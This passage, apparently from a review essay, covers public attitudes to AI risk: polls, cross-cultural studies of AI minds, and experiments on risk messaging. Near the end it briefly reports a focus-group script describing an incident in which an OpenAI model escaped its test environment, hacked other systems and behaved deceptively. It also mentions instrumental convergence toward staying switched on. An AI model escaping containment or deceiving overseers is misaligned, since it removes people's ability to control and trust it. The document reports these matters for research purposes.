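Concern about extreme dangers is also common. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast in an October 2026 poll by AP-NORC. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority.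 That fits the preference for a doctor who takes a computer's advice but makes the final decision.

Worry has grown since 2023, though not steadily. Rethink Priorities estimated that a random adult in early 2025 had a 57% to 59% chance of being more worried than a random adult in spring 2023 (50% would mean no change). The chance of being more worried than a random adult in mid-2024 was only 51%.

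Much of this worry is about what people will do with AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, reports an October 2025 survey of 403 US adults about 16 possible dangers. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest. A machine's feelings have little bearing on any of these, since the malice can come from the person using it.

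Superintelligence ranked 13th, but scores in the middle of the list were close together, and people were more than "somewhat concerned" about it on average. Participants had read about a superintelligence that takes over the planet's resources because its inventor told it to make as much money as possible. The description gave it a goal but no emotions, so people can evidently worry about an AI without imagining that it hates them.

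In the 2023 AIMS survey, Anthis and colleagues found that 75% of people thought AI might harm future generations, while one in five thought some AI was already sentient. So most of the people who saw a danger didn't say that AI could already feel.

### What a correlation of 0.2 means

Travis M. tried to predict people's average concern about AI from twelve characteristics, including age, gender, education, income, politics and knowledge of AI. Together they explained about 8% of the variation. Women and more spiritual people were slightly more worried, and the other characteristics made no noticeable difference. These results give a baseline for judging whether beliefs about AI's mind matter to the public's worry.

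In the same survey, spirituality had a correlation of 0.20 with concern about superintelligence, so it accounted for 4% of the variation in that concern (0.20 squared).

If worry scores average 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, guessing 50 for everyone gives a typical error of 10 points. Knowing how spiritual each person is reduces that error only to 9.8. If both measures follow a bell curve and you divide people into a more spiritual half and a less spiritual half, about 56% of the more spiritual half will be more worried than the median person, compared with 44% of the less spiritual half. You could see that difference in a large survey, but you would often be wrong if you used it to predict how worried a particular person is.

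A weak correlation can still matter for the country as a whole. If a belief causes worry, and an event strengthens everyone's belief by one standard deviation, a correlation of 0.2 implies that average worry will rise by 0.2 standard deviations. That is conventionally a small effect, but it would apply to millions of people.

### Beliefs about AI compared with other predictors

The table compares correlations from two US surveys. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) uses what 1,099 adults in the 2023 AIMS survey said about whether AI might harm people or cause extinction. Zhao and colleagues asked 300 people how much AI made them fear for society.

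| Belief or experience | Correlation with perceived danger | Variation explained | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI systems | −0.43 | 18% | Bullock and colleagues |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.39 | 15% | Bullock and colleagues |
| Trust in governments | −0.31 | 10% | Bullock and colleagues |
| AI can operate without human help | 0.28 | 8% | Zhao and colleagues |
| AI's interests match those of humans | −0.28 | 8% | Zhao and colleagues |
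| Contact with AI and news about it | −0.11 | 1% | Bullock and colleagues |
| AI is intelligent | 0.05 | less than 1% | Zhao and colleagues |

The belief that AI can act independently explained about as much of the variation in worry as all twelve characteristics together in the Clearer Thinking survey. The comparison is rough because the surveys measured worry differently. People also answered the questions about AI's independence and its danger in the same questionnaire, so a generally gloomy view of AI may have influenced both answers.

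Trust looks like the strongest predictor of worry about AI, but partly because of how the survey questions were worded. To measure trust in AI companies, for example, researchers asked whether developers could control all current and future versions of an AI, and answering no comes close to stating a worry. Low trust could also be a result of worry, not only a cause.

Each correlation in the table could have more than one explanation. The app experiments by Zhao and colleagues also provide evidence of cause and effect for independence and matching interests, but Bullock and colleagues have no comparable experiment on trust.

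Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 US adults in May 2024 and used regression to estimate how each characteristic relates to concern about AI when the others stay the same. On a seven-point scale, women scored 0.27 points higher than men, and people who used tools such as ChatGPT scored 0.26 points lower than those who didn't. Concern was 0.17 points lower for each extra point of trust in science and 0.08 points higher for each extra point of religiosity. Again, the direction of causation is uncertain, since people who are worried about AI may avoid using it.

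Surveys differ on what predicts attitudes towards AI. *Attitudes towards AI* reports no reliable gender difference, but more negative attitudes among older people and those inclined to believe in conspiracies. The survey by Palm and colleagues found no difference in concern between political parties. By September 2026, though, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). If the two groups were equal in size, that gap would be a correlation of about 0.24, meaning that party accounts for about 6% of the variation in answers. Politics may have become more important, or asking about "very serious" risks may reveal a difference that other questions miss.

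Neither Palm and colleagues nor Travis M. included beliefs about AI's mind among their predictors. Palm and colleagues did ask whether people worried that robots might become conscious, but they counted the answer as part of overall concern, not as a possible cause of it. Neither survey measured how exposed people's own jobs were to AI, so neither can show whether a threatened job matters more than a belief about machine feelings.

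*Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application* (Dong, Conway and colleagues, 2026) is perhaps the closest test. It compares job requirements with the traits people perceive in AI. But the link it finds between this comparison and fear is also correlational, and it concerns AI in particular jobs rather than AI in general.

### The missing measurement

Nobody seems to have used a representative sample to measure how well the requirement belief, that real intelligence needs feelings or a conscience, predicts worry about AI. It would be easier to find out whether people who see more feeling in AI also worry more, because the 2023 AIMS data are public and include questions on both.

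A low correlation between how much feeling people attribute to AI and how much they worry about it wouldn't prove that AI's apparent lack of feeling has no effect on worry. If almost everyone thinks AI feels nothing, this belief can't explain why some people worry more than others, just as oxygen can't explain why one house burned down and its neighbor didn't. People differ more in what they conclude from the lack of feeling, so researchers would also have to ask about that.

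If a machine's lack of feeling reassures some people and alarms others, the two reactions could cancel out in a survey. Suppose people who think AI has some feeling rate their worry at 4 out of 7. Among those who think it has none, half are reassured and answer 3, while the other half are alarmed and answer 5. Both groups average 4, so the correlation between seeing feeling in AI and worry is zero, even though the belief has moved everyone in the second group by a full point. A researcher who also looked at the spread of answers might notice this, and could then ask people whether a machine without feelings would lack a motive to do harm or lack a reason to stop.

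## How attitudes to AI minds and AI risk differ between countries

Most participants in the studies so far live in the United States or Britain, where attitudes to AI are unusual. Americans are among the most worried people in most international polls. Psychologists have looked for cultural explanations, usually by comparing East Asia with the West, and have fairly good evidence that people in the two regions want different things from a machine with a mind. The evidence that this difference explains who worries about AI is much weaker.

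### Which countries worry most

*Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of how people in 25 countries feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. Across these countries, the median shares were 34% for people more concerned than excited, 16% for those more excited than concerned, and 42% for those who felt both equally.

Pew repeated the question in 37 countries between February and June 2026, and a median of 37% were mainly concerned about AI (TechSpot, *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market*, 2026). The increase since the earlier survey may only reflect the different set of countries. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), Pew's report on the survey, describes concern as especially widespread in high-income countries. The trend is clearer within the United States,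 where the share rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026).

The polling company Gallup reached a more positive conclusion within a week of Pew's report. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, reports that optimism outweighs concern across 37 countries, though people in Western countries express a lot of worry. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, notes that in 25 of the countries, most adults who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives.

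Another poll, which GZERO Media (2026) reported in June, asked whether AI would make society better or worse. YouGov's *AI's rise sparks more caution than optimism across 17 markets* asked people to describe their feelings about AI's role over the next decade. The table shows the countries at each end of the results.

| Survey | Most worried or negative | Least worried or most positive |
|---|---|---|
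| Pew, 25 countries, 2025 | United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece (about half mainly concerned) | South Korea (16% mainly concerned) |
| Pew, 37 countries, 2026 | Australia (53% mainly concerned), United States and Brazil (52%), Canada (50%) | Israel (the only country with more people mainly excited than mainly concerned) |
| Gallup, 37 countries, 2026 | United States, Egypt and Palestine (more negative feelings than positive) | The other 34 countries |
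| GZERO Media, 2026 | United States and Canada | Nigeria, then Vietnam, India and Brazil |
| YouGov, 17 markets | France (27% "concerned"), United States (26%), Great Britain (25%) | Hong Kong (33% optimistic) |

The South Korean figure comes from the Pew Research Center's overview of its 2025 survey. The highest figures for 2026 come from a summary by the Russian news agency АПН, *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026).

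Southeast Asian countries are also among the most optimistic about AI, according to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), part of the annual AI Index, which uses 30-country surveys by the market research company Ipsos. It reports that over 80% of people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expect AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. This figure is weak evidence of optimism, because people who expect AI to change their lives for the worse would also agree.

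### Why the rankings keep changing

In *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026), a senior Gallup scientist says that worry about AI "appears to be a uniquely Western phenomenon". The Netherlands, Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta all ranked near the top for worry. But the scientist had no results yet for Germany or France, and Egypt and Palestine were two of the three countries where negative feelings prevailed. Brazil's place near the top of both Pew surveys also doesn't fit the claim well.

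How positive a country seems about AI depends heavily on the question. About half of Brazilians are mainly concerned about AI in daily life, yet Brazil is among the countries most optimistic that AI will make society better. Indonesians were the most likely to choose "cautious" in the YouGov survey (34%), but Indonesia is also among the countries most excited about AI in Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*. These answers are compatible, since people can be excited about AI or expect it to improve society and still be cautious or worried about it.

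South Korea had the smallest share of people who were mainly concerned about AI in 2025. But in 2026 it tied with Australia for the largest share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs (76%), and it had the largest share who expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor (54%). Opinion may have changed in the year between the surveys, but more probably, many South Koreans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs and are excited about it anyway.

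A country can also appear calm about AI because many of its people have no opinion. On Pew's question about jobs, a median of 25% weren't sure. In Thailand and the Philippines, people who were unsure outnumbered those who expected AI to lead to job losses. TechSpot reports that in many middle-income countries, richer and better educated people were more likely to expect job losses, largely because poorer and less educated people were more often unsure. If those who are unsure form opinions as AI spreads, surveys could show more worry in these countries even if nobody's existing opinion changes.

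Lau and Nugroho acknowledge in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that a question that is clear to people in one country may confuse people in another, because familiarity with AI varies so much. People in different countries may also use the answer options differently. Survey researchers have often found that East Asians choose the middle of a scale more than Americans do. Pew's "equally concerned and excited" is a natural choice for anyone with that habit, and it was the most common answer in 15 of the 25 countries in 2025. On agree-or-disagree questions, the usual problem is a habit of agreeing regardless of the statement, which would make the same country look both more excited and more nervous.

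National averages also hide large differences within countries. In Greece, 59% of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 18% of those under 35. This 41-point gap is wider than the one between the United States and South Korea. Older and younger Greeks grew up with the same language and much the same religion, so culture in that broad sense can't explain the gap.

A more basic limitation of these polls is that their general questions about concern can't show whether people in one country fear a machine with bad intentions more than people in another do. Pew's question is about AI in daily life, which could make people think of jobs, scams or their children's homework. Respondents in the GZERO Media poll, though, often described AI taking control as a source of anxiety.

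### What Chinese and American people want from AI

*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examines what kind of AI people would ideally like to have. It starts from a well-known theory in cultural psychology, which holds that many European Americans see themselves as independent individuals who act on their surroundings, while many Chinese people see themselves as connected to their surroundings and shaped by them. The researchers expected African Americans, who are familiar with both outlooks, to fall in between.

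In a pilot study, 373 people chose one of seven pictures to show whether a person or their environment should influence the other more. The pictures ranged from 1 (the environment strongly influences the person) to 7 (the person strongly influences the environment). European Americans averaged 4.47, African Americans 4.20 and Chinese participants 3.62. The difference between the two American groups could be due to chance.

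The main study had 127 European American, 105 African American and 116 Chinese participants. Each read about one of six imaginary future AI systems, such as one that manages a home or one that detects errors on an assembly line. They then rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for people to control the AI and to feel connected with it.

| Importance for people | European American | African American | Chinese |
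|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling what the AI does | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Feeling connected with the AI | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |

The gap between the Chinese and European American groups is medium for control (*d* of about 0.5, calculated from the published figures) and very large for connection (about 1.15). A general habit of giving high ratings can't explain both gaps, since Chinese participants rated connection higher but control lower than European Americans did. Chinese participants still wanted control, with an average rating well above the middle of the scale.

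Participants also chose between pairs of descriptions of their ideal AI. The table shows the share who preferred the more active or humanlike option in each pair.

| Ideal AI | European American | African American | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Has autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Is spontaneous when performing tasks | 25% | 31% | 63% |
| Has a personal connection with people | 21% | 36% | 66% |
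| Takes part in social situations | 20% | 35% | 66% |
| Has a body or other tangible form | 28% | 34% | 66% |
| Needs care from people as well as giving it | 17% | 31% | 59% |
| Behaves differently in different situations | 33% | 40% | 89% |
| Interacts with people on its own terms | 20% | 20% | 52% |

More than three quarters of the Chinese group wanted an AI with feelings, and about as many wanted one with autonomy, compared with about a quarter of European Americans. These differences are larger than most psychological studies find. African Americans live in the same country as European Americans and see much of the same news about AI, but were nearly twice as likely to want AI to have emotions.

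The wording of the questions may have widened some gaps. One of the two largest differences was on "Behaves differently across different situations", which could mean tactful or unreliable, and which participants in China read in Chinese. Ge and colleagues also recruited the groups through different survey companies. The Chinese participants were younger on average than the European Americans (32 against 40), and more of them were men (70% against 46%). About a third of the people recruited in China failed the attention checks, compared with about a tenth of European Americans. The differences remained when the researchers accounted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI, and when they included the people who had failed the attention checks. But samples of about a hundred volunteers can't represent China or the United States.

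Ge and colleagues didn't measure worry, so their results bear on AI risk only indirectly. In the American experiments with the office assistant Corion, describing an AI as autonomous made AI seem slightly more harmful. People who consider autonomy part of an ideal AI might not react that way. But Ge's participants were imagining an AI that had turned out well, and the same person could want an ideal AI to be autonomous and be alarmed by a real one that a company had built to sell things. One of the app experiments by Zhao and colleagues included people in both China and the United States, and autonomy still raised the average perceived threat to society.

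### Machines that seem human

The preference for connection also appears in attitudes to chatbots. *Cultural Variation in Attitudes Toward Social Chatbots* (Folk, Wu and Heine, 2025) reports two studies with a total of 1,659 people. In the first, students of East Asian heritage expected to enjoy a conversation with a chatbot more than students of European heritage did, and felt less uncomfortable about someone else forming a bond with one. The second found a similar pattern in adults in China and Japan compared with adults in the United States.

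East Asian participants were also more inclined to ascribe human traits to technology, and this tendency statistically explained the difference in attitudes. This is some evidence that seeing a mind in a machine can make people friendlier to it. The direction of causation is uncertain, though, because people who enjoy talking to chatbots may start to describe them in human terms. These attitudes also concern companionship more than danger, and someone can look forward to chatting with a machine and still think that AI might escape human control.

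Dang and Liu's *Robots are friends as well as foes* (2021) found that people in the United States and China were ambivalent towards robots with minds. This ambivalence makes sense if a mind makes a robot both a better ally and a more capable enemy. Their *A growth mindset about human minds promotes positive responses to intelligent technology* (2022) found that people who believe human minds can grow respond more positively to intelligent technology, perhaps because they expect to keep up with it. If this belief is more common in some countries than in others, it could produce national differences in attitudes that are unrelated to what people think a machine feels.

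In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement and Trust Globally* (2025), an experimental study in ten countries, 3,500 people talked with a real chatbot. When they judged how human it was, they thought less about consciousness than about practical matters, such as whether the conversation flowed and whether the chatbot understood their point of view. More humanlike designs made people see the chatbot as more human, but some features that increased trust in Brazil could reduce it in Japan. This is hard to reconcile with any simple theory that only East Asians welcome humanlike machines.

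### Does animism explain the difference?

A popular explanation for Japanese affection for robots is animism, the belief that objects, places or natural things have a spirit. In Shinto, Japan's traditional religion, mountains, trees and sometimes tools have sacred spirits. Ge and colleagues quote the Japanese roboticist Kohei Ogawa, who says that in Japan "we can always see a deity inside an object". Someone who thinks a tree can have a spirit may not find it strange for a robot to have a mind.

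*Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots, Algorithms, and Artificial Intelligence* (Yam and colleagues, 2023) offers religion, history and exposure to machines as reasons why Asians might accept machines more readily than Westerners do. The article is a theoretical perspective on existing research, so it makes the idea plausible but does not test how much each reason contributes.

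Animism seems to be related to mind perception. In two studies reported in *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks*, Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2022) measured how strongly people held animistic beliefs, how much they tended to see robots in general as having minds, spirits or human qualities, and how far they ascribed thoughts, emotions and intentions to particular robots. People with stronger animistic beliefs were more inclined to see robots in general this way, and people with that inclination ascribed more mental capacities to the particular robots.

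The second study also found that participants from Germany and the United States had a more human-centered idea of a robot's mind than participants from Japan and South Korea. The Western participants ascribed mental capacities to a robot to the extent that they saw it as humanlike, while the East Asian participants' judgments depended more on whether they thought robots could have mental properties at all. Ge and colleagues make the related point that people may treat a machine as active and alive without likening it to a person. If they are right, questionnaires about "humanlike" machines could underestimate how much mind East Asians see in them.

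But animism would have to make people *like* robots as well as see minds in them, and that step is weaker, since a spirit can be frightening. *Does Japan really have robot mania?* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2009) compared staff at a Japanese and an American university using ordinary questions and a test of automatic associations, which measures how quickly people pair ideas such as "robot" and "pleasant". The Japanese staff had much more experience with robots, but on the automatic test both groups associated pleasant things more with humans than with robots, and weapons more with robots than with humans. University staff aren't typical of either country, and the study predates modern AI, but it gives little sign of a special automatic fondness for robots in Japan. It also counts against exposure as an explanation, since more experience hadn't produced warmer associations.

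Shinto is a Japanese religion, so it can't explain why Chinese participants in the studies by Ge and Folk were so welcoming of AI, though a broader East Asian tradition might. Religion is also a poor explanation for rapid change. АПН reports that concern about AI has risen in recent years, especially among young people, and lists Japan, Poland, Sweden, Brazil and Australia among the countries where the increase is most noticeable. Animism in Japan can't have changed as much in so short a time.

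Films and stories may also influence attitudes. Ge and colleagues contrast *The Terminator* with the Japanese film *Sayonara*, in which a robot reads poems to a dying woman, and report that American audiences were astonished to see androids more sensitive than people. The contrast is suggestive, but two films are weak evidence. Film-makers respond to what audiences already believe, so even a systematic difference between Japanese and American films could be a result of public attitudes as much as a cause of them.

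### Economic hopes, news and trust

Differences between countries in worry about AI match economic expectations more closely than religion. Ipsos reports that the countries most excited about AI, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, tend to be those where most people think it will help their economy. GZERO Media also links optimism to economic expectations. Nigeria was the most positive country in Pew's 2026 survey, and the only one where more people said AI would create jobs than said it would destroy them (27% against 26%).

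The connection could partly reflect general optimism, because people who are hopeful about AI will tend to answer both questions hopefully. South Korea also shows that people can expect heavy job losses without feeling mainly concerned. Still, economic expectations can explain why optimism is common in countries as culturally different as Nigeria, Vietnam and India, whereas East Asian religion cannot.

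People in rich countries have also heard more about AI. In The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026), the Pew researcher Moira Fagan connects this with their fear for jobs, since people who have heard a lot about AI are more likely to expect it to eliminate work. But people who have heard more about AI can also be keener on it. In 2025, 39% of South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. Perhaps people who follow AI come to believe both that it will be impressive and that it will take jobs.

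Trust may also matter, since it was the strongest predictor of worry in the American survey by Bullock and colleagues. Across the 30 countries in the Ipsos survey, 54% trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, but that average can't show whether people in more trusting countries worry less. In seven middle-income countries surveyed by Pew, a median of 43% trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the European Union. Fagan thinks this partly reflects a recent improvement in opinions of China generally. If so, the answers partly measure what people think of the country as a whole.

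The worry in Gallup's poll may also have causes unrelated to whether people think machines can feel. Pablo Diego-Rosell, the Gallup scientist, suggested to Gault that people who already live with a lot of stress may react more negatively to AI, which might help explain the results in Egypt and Palestine. Gault points out that Palestinians also have a more specific reason to worry, because Israel has used AI to choose bombing targets in Gaza.

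### Do people with a more moral idea of intelligence worry less?

People who regard good character as part of intelligence might expect an intelligent machine to be good, and so worry less about it. At first sight, polls support this. According to Niu's review, ideas of intelligence are more social and moral in Asia, Africa and South America than in the West, and polls show that many of the countries most worried about AI are Western.

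The match is weaker than it looks. On this theory, Brazilians should be calm about AI, but they are about as concerned as Americans. The best evidence of moral concepts of intelligence comes from particular groups, such as Chewa speakers in rural Zambia, whose views a national poll can't isolate. Each poll gives a single average for Nigeria, though Yoruba and Igbo speakers seem to mean different things by intelligence. And if people know the technology mainly by the English abbreviation "AI", their own word for intelligence may not affect what they think of it.

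It isn't clear what the theory should predict, because people who share a belief about what intelligence requires can draw opposite conclusions about the same machine, as Ruth and Omar do. A country's average worry would hide that disagreement.

Even a perfect match between national averages wouldn't settle the question, because a pattern between countries can be the reverse of the pattern within them. Gallup's results come close to a real example. Frequent AI users tend to worry less about AI, but people in wealthy countries with many daily users tend to worry more. The invented figures below show how the same reversal could happen with ideas of intelligence.

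| | Count morality as part of intelligence | Worried, among those who do | Worried, among those who don't | Worried overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 80% | 40% | 30% | 38% |
| Country B | 20% | 65% | 55% | 57% |

People in Country A are more likely to see morality as part of intelligence, and they worry much less about AI. But within each country, people who hold this view are ten points more worried than those who don't. Country A is less worried for some other reason, such as a growing economy. Anyone who saw only the first and last columns would wrongly conclude that seeing morality as part of intelligence makes people worry less.

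Comparing more countries is of limited help. With 37 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.33 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Neighboring countries also share history, religion and trade, so they aren't fully independent cases. A moral concept of intelligence seems to be more common where incomes are lower and people have heard less about AI, so the effects of these factors are very hard to separate.

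Researchers would have to measure both things in the same people. None of the polls and studies above did so, and Ge and colleagues measured neither. A survey could ask people in several countries whether someone brilliant but selfish counts as intelligent, using each language's everyday word for "intelligent". It could then ask how dangerous a more intelligent AI would be. Comparing people within each country would remove most of the influence of national income and news.

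An experiment like those of Myers and Everett, which have so far covered only Britain, would be better still. The Kokwet of western Kenya would be good participants, because they have separate words for mere sharpness (*kwelat*) and unselfish cleverness (*utat*). Researchers could describe only what a machine can do, since saying it had *utat* would tell people it was unselfish. They could describe a more capable machine to half of the participants, then ask everyone which word fits the machine and how much harm it might cause. If greater ability made people more willing to use *utat*, and those who used it saw less danger, the word's moral meaning would be a plausible reason.

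## What follows for explaining AI risk to the public

Explanations of AI risk have to reach people who disagree about what machines are like, and often about what intelligence is. Experiments show that a short text can change what people think about AI, though often only modestly. The text's topic seems to matter more than whether it makes machines sound human. Nobody seems to have tested a warning written to correct the requirement belief or the moral inference, so advice about either rests on indirect evidence.

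### Telling people what a chatbot's motives are

In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn, 2023), people talked to a chatbot that offered mental health support. Before they started, they read either that the chatbot cared about them, that it had no motives, or that it was malicious and would try to deceive them. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 310 people took part, each for about half an hour. Half of each group used a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, and the other half used ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that follows simple rules. Among people who used the same chatbot, only the description differed.

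The table shows average ratings from the study's supplementary tables, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Read that it cares | Read that it has no motives | Read that it is manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 is trustworthy | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.81 |
| GPT-3 is empathetic | 5.24 | 4.15 | 3.88 |
| GPT-3 gives effective mental health advice | 4.52 | 3.65 | 3.58 |
| ELIZA is trustworthy | 1.83 | 1.88 | 2.02 |

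People told that GPT-3 was caring trusted it much more than people told it was manipulative (*d* of about 0.8). For ELIZA, the descriptions made no reliable difference, presumably because people could see within a few minutes how little it could do. A description may matter most when a machine is good enough that people remain unsure what to make of it. Today's chatbots are far better than GPT-3, but most people have now used them, so the effect could be larger or smaller than it was in 2023.

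People who read that GPT-3 had no motives trusted it nearly as much as those who read that it cared. Telling people that an AI has no motives therefore doesn't seem to work as a warning. But every participant read that GPT-3 was caring, manipulative or without motives, so the study can't show whether the caring description raised trust or the manipulative one lowered it.

People were also more likely to believe a good description of the chatbot than a bad one. MIT News reports that 88% of those who read the caring description believed it, compared with 44% of those who read the manipulative one. In ASU News' *Friend or foe?*, Pataranutaporn says that many people understand that AI has no feelings and can still picture it as caring. If so, someone who is sure that machines don't feel may still trust one as if it meant well.

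### Do extinction warnings crowd out present harms?

Critics often object that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and the rest in Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions, which presented AI as a threat to humanity, as a source of present harm or as beneficial. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in content.

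The table shows how many points the extinction headlines added to average ratings. A dash means that the researchers report no result.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI could cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Immediate harms are likely (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

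Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual significance threshold, three or four of that many tests would appear to show an effect even if the headlines had changed nothing, so they corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, only the two figures in the first row and the 0.18 below them remained significant.

The drop of 0.42 is the only result that suggests distraction, and it narrowly missed the corrected significance threshold (*p* = 0.051). It did not appear again in Study 3, which had more participants. Whichever headlines people read, they still thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than a catastrophe.

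The experiments measured opinions just after people had read the headlines. But newspapers have limited front-page space, and a foundation that funds research on extinction can't spend the same money on bias. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, and accepts that the results are evidence against extinction talk distracting individuals from present harms, but not necessarily against it distracting institutions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the claim about institutions too. One form of that claim is that extinction talk causes hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. But ChatGPT's success may have caused the investment, which then caused the worry about extinction.

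### Concrete harms compared with extinction

Extinction warnings may be a poor way to get people to act, even if they don't harm other causes. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 US adults. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time, so each message appeared about 3,500 times.

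Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and those about extinction came last overall. Extinction ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages against each other, so it can't show how persuasive any of them is. If all 18 had convinced everyone, one would still have come last. It also doesn't show whether people came to believe anything new, since a worker who already fears for her job will probably pick the message about jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues work for organizations that campaign or advise on such issues, and they wanted to find messages that get people to sign petitions or contact politicians, which is a different aim from explaining a risk.

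People may avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle with dangers they have never experienced, but nobody has directly tested these explanations for AI. A simpler explanation is that people find extinction less likely than losing a job.

However, catastrophic risks can be made concrete. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played scripts about AI risk to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). The first script cited warnings from the heads of AI companies, which convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. The second replaced these warnings with a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. People in these groups no longer dismissed future dangers as scaremongering, and many were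 horrified.

The second script also included an admission that the subject sounds like science fiction, and some of its other arguments were different, so the incident may not explain the whole effect. Engagious reports no scores or numbers of participants. But its finding fits the results of an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*. Every story about AI harm raised concern, and stories about an individual victim raised it more than statistics did, apparently because readers found them more vivid.

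### Which arguments change people's minds

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll of about 500 Americans in which the research group AI Impacts compared arguments directly. Participants estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something close to it, read one of eleven arguments, including a dummy argument that AI might contribute a lot to music, and estimated the chance again. The real arguments raised estimates by about 1.3 percentage points on average. Overall, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it.

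Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people misusing powerful tools or events moving too fast, did best. Arguments that AI would be like a rival species, or a capable agent with the wrong goals, did somewhat worse. This would make sense if many listeners doubt that a machine can have its own aims. But the poll was so small that the differences between arguments could easily be due to chance, and even the dummy argument ranked third for how compelling people found it.

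An appeal to expert opinion did worst. As a reader of the post pointed out, that may be because it mentioned a 5% chance of extinction. The median participant had initially estimated 11%, so the experts' figure may have sounded reassuring.

Specialists' opinions are also hard to change. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Each read one of four texts: a summary of the risks by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology in general, a vivid scenario of the near future, or a news article that didn't mention extinction. They rated nine statements about AI before and after reading. Their opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the shift was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

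Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. With groups that small, the survey would probably have missed any difference between two texts smaller than a large effect (*d* of about 0.85). It can therefore show only that no text worked much better than the others, not that arguments don't work on experts.

Field also found that experts who expected future AIs to be tools without their own goals tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI. Many were unfamiliar with the arguments against this view. For example, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that unfamiliarity with such arguments causes some of the skepticism.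 But people who are already worried have more reason to read about these ideas, and the correlation between knowing the term and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was only 0.23.

A longer event can apparently shift views more. At a public talk and discussion on AI extinction risk at Harvard in March 2026, the median estimate of the risk among 89 attendees rose from 50% to 70%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). These people had chosen to attend and were unusually worried beforehand, and there was no comparison group.

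### Does human-sounding language matter?

Many researchers object to describing AI in human terms because they think words such as "thinks" and "decides" mislead the public. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such words change opinions. Most of their 815 US participants read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems, written in either human-sounding or plain language. The human-sounding version said that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version referred to the mechanisms behind them. Participants answered questions before and after reading, including whether people might lose control of AI and who is responsible when it causes harm.

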